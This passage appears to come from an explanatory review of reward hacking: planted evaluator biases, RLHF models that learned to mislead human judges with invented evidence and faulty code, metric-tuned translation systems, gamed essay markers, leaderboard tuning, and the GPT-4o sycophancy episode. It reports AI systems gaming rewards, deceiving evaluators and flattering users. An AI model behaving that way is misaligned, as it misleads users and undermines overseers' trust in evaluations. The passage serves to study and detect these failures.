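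Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. It began as early as step 68 for blessings in health answers, and as late as steps 460 and 478 for self-praise. Hacking tended to begin early for features that already occurred as often in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was initially more common in bad answers, so the normal score discouraged it at first. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but it suggests that the most dangerous biases may be those that favor features that look like signs of quality.

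A planted bias could make the trained model much worse. On HealthBench, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the model trained without a planted bias.

Because the step at which hacking begins is known for each run, the testbed can also be used to measure how well a detector works. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics from a training run and compares early answers with late ones to find a feature that becomes more common. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, compared with 198 to 420 for general coding agents. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Real evaluators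 also have several biases at once, and detecting hacking doesn't fix the reward.

### Accurate reward models that teach badly

A developer choosing between reward models usually consults a benchmark, which measures accuracy on fixed texts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. One part covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

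The benchmark predicted results well for best-of-n sampling. The researchers had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Most of those tests have checkable answers, so the result may not carry over fully to essays.

The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Reward models that matched the policy led to similarly good results with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. Those that didn't match led to much worse results, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark.

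Reward models were mismatched with the policy in two ways. Some had been trained on prompts unlike those used to train the policy. Others were built on a different line of models, which mattered more. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet reward models built on the Llama version often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model with the highest score.

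Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Take two reward models that rank eight answers identically. One spreads its scores from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other from 0.50 to 0.51. Best-of-eight sampling selects the same answer with either. A basic policy-gradient algorithm, however, moves the policy by

$$g = \text{average of } \big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the change that would make answer $y$ more likely. If the second model's scores are a scaled-down copy of the first's, its updates are 80 times smaller.

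*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can make training extremely slow if its scores for the policy's answers have little variance. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can produce a better policy in the same time. The variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy but not another. This might contribute to the effect of lineage, though Malik and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

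GRPO cancels the factor of 80 by dividing by each group's standard deviation, but that enlarges the evaluator's noise too.

### Wrong answers that people believe

In all these experiments, a better judge could in principle detect the policy's tricks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human judges. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to earn human approval on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People then had a few minutes per item to judge whether the answers were right.

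People approved of more of the models' answers after training, but the models weren't right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had instructed them to mislead anyone, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

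The models were small by today's standards, and people with more time would have caught more errors. Still, the result limits what a developer can learn from new human ratings. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve of 60% overall. If training raises the acceptance of wrong answers to 64% and changes nothing else, approval rises to 72%. An evaluator corrected with these new ratings would show a 12-point improvement. Wen and colleagues could tell that their models had not improved because both tasks have answer keys, which essays and personal advice lack.

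## Evaluators in public use: rankings, essay marking and chat products

Outside research labs, a high score can win publicity for a developer or a university place for a student. Several public cases show how people and companies responded to these incentives. These cases were not experiments, so the reason for a high score is usually open to dispute.

### Translation systems tuned to the metrics

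Thirty-six teams entered WMT's translation competition in 2025, too many for human raters to assess every system. The organisers first ranked all the systems with an automatic score called AutoRank. For each language pair, they picked the eight best-scoring "constrained" systems (open models of at most 20 billion parameters), then added the best-scoring of the remaining systems until they had about 18 for people to rate. For systems that people didn't rate, the automatic ranking became the official result.

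For most language pairs, AutoRank averages five evaluators: two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three trained metrics (MetricX-24, XCOMET and CometKiwi). A team can use evaluators of this kind to choose its own translations. One way is best-of-n sampling with a metric that needs no reference text. Another is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates $K$ candidates, treats each one in turn as the reference text, and keeps the candidate that a metric $m$ scores highest on average:

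$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m(y, y_k)$$

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their ranking might favour systems that do this. They had included LLM judges partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had used the same judging prompt, GEMBA, as a training reward.

In November, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported human ratings for 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from Tencent, had the best automatic score on 15 of them. By average human score, it was the best machine on only one of those 15, English–Korean, and its median place was fourth. Tencent had trained the system by GRPO with a larger version of XCOMET and the GEMBA prompt as rewards, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest explains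 the gap.

The separate scores for English–Czech fit this explanation.

| System | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score | Place by human score (of 19 machines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 89.4 | 87.1 | 2nd |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 69.9 | 66.1 | 17th |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | 89.7 | 80.8 | 6th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 91.5 | 88.7 | 1st |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.565 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 3rd |

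Shy-hunyuan-MT led on all three trained metrics, but both LLM judges ranked it third. Laniqo, which also used metrics to pick its translations, had the second-best XCOMET score, but human raters ranked it near the bottom.

Other systems moved further than Shy-hunyuan-MT. The next table gives some of the largest shifts, counting only the 18 machine systems that people rated for each pair.

| Language pair | System | Automatic place | Human place | Known use of metrics to pick translations |
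|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | 2nd | 16th (tied) | Yes |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 12th (tied) | In training |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15th | 2nd | No |
| English–Japanese | In2x | 2nd | 12th | Yes |
| English–Japanese | Mistral Medium | 10th | 3rd | No |
| English–Chinese | Claude 4 | 12th | 3rd | No |

Algharb is one exception to this pattern. It also used minimum Bayes risk decoding, but it rose from fourth to first in Chinese and from seventh to second in Japanese.

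Cohere made CommandA-WMT by training its Command A model further for translation and adding minimum Bayes risk decoding on a MetricX metric. People rated both models on eight language pairs. CommandA-WMT had the better automatic score on all eight and the better human score on six. In Czech–German, its automatic score was higher than Command A's, but its human score was lower, at 85.6 against 86.8. Most of the automatic gains were therefore matched by gains in human ratings, though these may have come from the extra training rather than the decoding.

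Egyptian Arabic was the other exception, where the tuned version fell from 74.0 to 34.6. This is probably because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and annotators had instructions to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80 on stories, social media and speech, but 0.9 on news, perhaps because Egyptian newspapers usually use Standard Arabic.

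Averaging AutoRank's five evaluators hid the fact that GPT-4.1's five highest-scored systems in Egyptian Arabic were the same five that people scored highest, although in a different order. The Command A judge, given the same prompt, which named the target language, ranked Algharb first, but people gave that system 3.2 out of 100.

The human ranking also has faults. On a shared set of items, the English–Japanese annotators' scores had a correlation of only 0.28, so In2x's exact place is uncertain. In Serbian, which uses two alphabets, some annotators marked every word of a translation as an error because it was in Latin letters, and their scores for this one fault ranged from 10 to 90. Kocmi and colleagues still conclude that human evaluation should take precedence, and they made the human results official wherever they had them.

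This evidence does not show how much of Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead in automatic scores came from its rewards. Measuring that would take a second version, trained the same way but without the metrics. The model has only 7 billion parameters, yet it finished in the top five with human raters on 13 of the 15 language pairs. Training against metrics may have improved its translations while also raising its automatic scores by more than the improvement justified.

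### Essay marking before language models

Students have an even clearer incentive to write what an automated evaluator scores highly. In 1966, the educational psychologist Ellis Page argued that computers would soon grade essays, and two years later he published results from Project Essay Grade. The program counted surface features, such as the number of words, and fitted a formula that predicted human marks from the counts. Page called these features "proxes" because they only approximated the qualities he wanted to measure.

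Until the 1990s, computing was too expensive for the method to spread. In February 1999, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, began using its own program, e-rater, commercially. E-rater replaced the second of two human markers on the GMAT, the business-school entrance test. If its score differed from the first marker's by more than a point, another person decided the score.

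This arrangement limits what a test-taker can gain by fooling the program. An essay that earns 6 from e-rater and 2 from a person goes to a second person. ETS also looked for weaknesses by inviting writing experts to submit essays that would mislead e-rater. One entrant got the top score by repeating a few paragraphs dozens of times.

The strongest claim for automated marking came from a 2012 demonstration, sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation, in which nine programs marked eight sets of school essays, thousands in all. The investigators reported that the programs were as reliable as human markers. Critics of the claim included Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Five of the sets consisted of paragraphs rather than full essays, and some vendors had agreed to take part only if nobody tested the claim statistically.

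Another objection concerns the standard of comparison. The study compared human markers with each other, but it compared the programs with a "resolved" score derived from both markers. In half of the sets, this was the higher of the two marks whenever they differed. Even a simple average of two marks would favour the programs, because it contains less noise than either mark alone. Suppose two markers' scores have a correlation of 0.70. The average of the two then has a reliability of

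$$\frac{2 \times 0.70}{1 + 0.70} \approx 0.82$$

and a program exactly as accurate as one marker would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.82}$, or about 0.76, with that average. It would look better than a human marker without being so.

In 2012 Perelman reported that e-rater gave its top mark to an essay he had filled with nonsense and false facts. In 2014 he and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. Commercial marking programs gave some of these essays high marks.

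ETS replied that e-rater didn't mark important tests alone and wasn't meant to check facts. One of its researchers also argued that a student who could do well on everything the program measured would be writing well. BABEL's essays are a counterexample to that argument, because they did well on those measures but were meaningless. In 2018, ETS researchers published a filter to detect such essays.

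Perelman's essays show that undeserved high marks were possible, but not that students were getting them. He had weeks to experiment, while an exam candidate has one attempt. The essays also do not show how often e-rater mis-scored ordinary writing. The risk of students gaming the score was probably greatest in practice software and school tests that no person marked, where they could resubmit and see the new score.

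### A year of AI judges in schools

Modern language models can detect when an essay makes no sense. No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, introduced LLM judges in 2025. The judges compare pieces of writing in pairs, and a statistical model converts the results into a score for each pupil.

After a year, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) reviewed the results for reliability and validity in *The black box of AI assessment*. An assessment is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A ten-word spelling test can be highly reliable but still be a poor measure of how well a child writes.

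It was easy to show that the AI judges were reliable. They agreed with each other more than human judges do, and assessments that used them typically separated pupils more clearly relative to the measurement error. But Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that a judge that measured only essay length would also be very reliable.

They offer three kinds of evidence that the AI judges' scores are valid, but the imaginary length-counting judge might produce the same evidence. The AI judges' scores rise as children get older, and a child's score in one session predicts the next. Both would probably be true of a word count, since older children write more and some children consistently write more than others. In Australian schools, the scores also rose quickly at first and more slowly later, as expected, but essay length might well follow a similar curve.

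The remaining evidence is harder to explain by length alone. Two people agree on which of two pieces of creative writing is better about 85% of the time, and the AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. A judge that always chose the longer piece would presumably agree with people less often, but the article doesn't report that figure for the same pairs, although it would be easy to calculate.

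Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most come from human slips, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. She concludes that the AI is in some ways better than people at rewarding what people want. But if an AI judge were more accurate than a teacher overall, and its mistakes were independent of teachers' mistakes, it would agree with a teacher more than 85% of the time. If the AI judges avoid the slips and still agree with teachers slightly less often, they must differ from teachers more often in smaller ways.

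She also writes that she has tried to think like an attacker and can't find a systematic way to game the judges. This is honest but weak evidence, because the company sells the service and one expert's thought experiments are a much milder test than thousands of pupils with something to gain, and milder still than the thousands of attempts a policy makes in training. Christodoulou and Wheadon also raise the slower danger that an assessment changes teaching. If the judges rewarded long-winded writing, teachers would eventually teach it. One year is too short to see such an effect, and the company keeps human judgements in the process.

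### Chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes instead of using automated judges. Its ranking still became a target, because developers cite their models' places in it at launch and the press repeats them.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new open-weights model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the one people could download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes and tightened its own rules.

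Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem was wider. LMArena let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before the Llama 4 launch. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weights models together received less than 30%. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related automated benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

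LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, and disputed several of the figures. It said the 49.9% came from a different benchmark, which used an LLM judge instead of Arena votes. It also rejected the paper's simulation of private testing, in which the best-scoring of several versions was only lucky, because users might really prefer that version.

Both sides have a point. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to only a 53% win rate against an equal opponent. If the versions also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated one will score about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. New votes after release would remove the half that was due to luck. The rest would measure how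 well the version pleases Arena's voters, which a company can improve without making the model more useful.

LMArena had already begun to adjust for style in 2024. Its method extends the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \beta \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here $x$ lists an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type, and $\beta$ holds the estimated effects of these features on voters. The ranking uses $r$ alone. This method resembles AlpacaEval's length correction, but it applies to human votes and also corrects for formatting. Length had by far the largest effect.

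The Llama 4 episode suggests that style control may remove only a little of style's effect on rankings. The adjustment moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, still far above the downloadable version, which placed 32nd. The formula didn't include the experimental version's chatty tone or frequent emojis. But the two versions may also have differed in ability, and nobody outside Meta can separate that effect from the effect of style.

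Rankings with automated judges are no safer, since researchers have shown that answers without any content can score highly on them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the earlier version back by the next day, and paying users were due to get it later.

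Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen without any fault in the primary signal. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.5 from users. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight on user feedback, the total rewards are

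$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8\,(1-w) + 0.5\,w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6\,(1-w) + 0.9\,w$$

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once $w$ exceeds one third. Below that, the honest answer does and training favours it, so a developer who raises the weight gradually may see little change until the ranking reverses.

OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode, reports that offline tests didn't catch the problem, but some human testers found the model slightly "off". Their instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. In A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others the old, users responded well to the update, and OpenAI launched it. These tests could hardly have corrected the reward, because both the tests and the reward measured whether users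 liked the model in the short term.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the measurements look good.

OpenAI's account is unusually informative because the company made the mistake itself and had access to the training data. But it is a diagnosis after the fact. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from user feedback. The episode resembles the overoptimisation seen in controlled experiments, except that the flawed signal came directly from people.

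### What developers report about their own training

Companies seldom describe the evaluators they train against, but several technical reports give some details. These details are self-reported, and outsiders can't repeat the training runs.

According to its 2025 report on Kimi K2, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained the model on tasks without answer keys by having it judge its own answers. Kimi K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs against rubrics. Some criteria, such as clarity and relevance, apply generally, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot also kept updating the judge during training with results from tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgement on those would carry over to the rest.

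Two of Kimi K2's rules look like responses to reward hacking. An answer may not open by praising the user or the question, and it may not explain why it is a good answer. The second rule would penalise the self-praise that a policy learned from the bias Wang, Hao and colleagues planted. Moonshot acknowledges in its report that, because the rubrics discourage hedging, the judge may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study had a similar weakness.

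DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* says that the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1 took 1,700 reinforcement-learning steps. The company used a reward model for general helpfulness only in the last 400, because longer training against it could lead to reward hacking. This is a form of early stopping, and someone must have seen the effects of longer training to know when to stop.

More recent reports describe greater use of generative evaluators. According to its report on V3.2 (December 2025), DeepSeek used a generative reward model on general tasks, with separate rubrics for each prompt. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 (2026) describes generative reward models with several alternative rubrics, meant to make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them.

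The reports show that large developers train on fuzzy tasks with automated evaluators and expect policies to exploit those evaluators. The reports are much weaker evidence that the remedies work, because they mostly leave out how often the evaluators agree with experts, and they don't compare otherwise identical models trained with and without each safeguard. A company also has little reason to report a training run in which its evaluator failed, unless, as with GPT-4o, users have already noticed.
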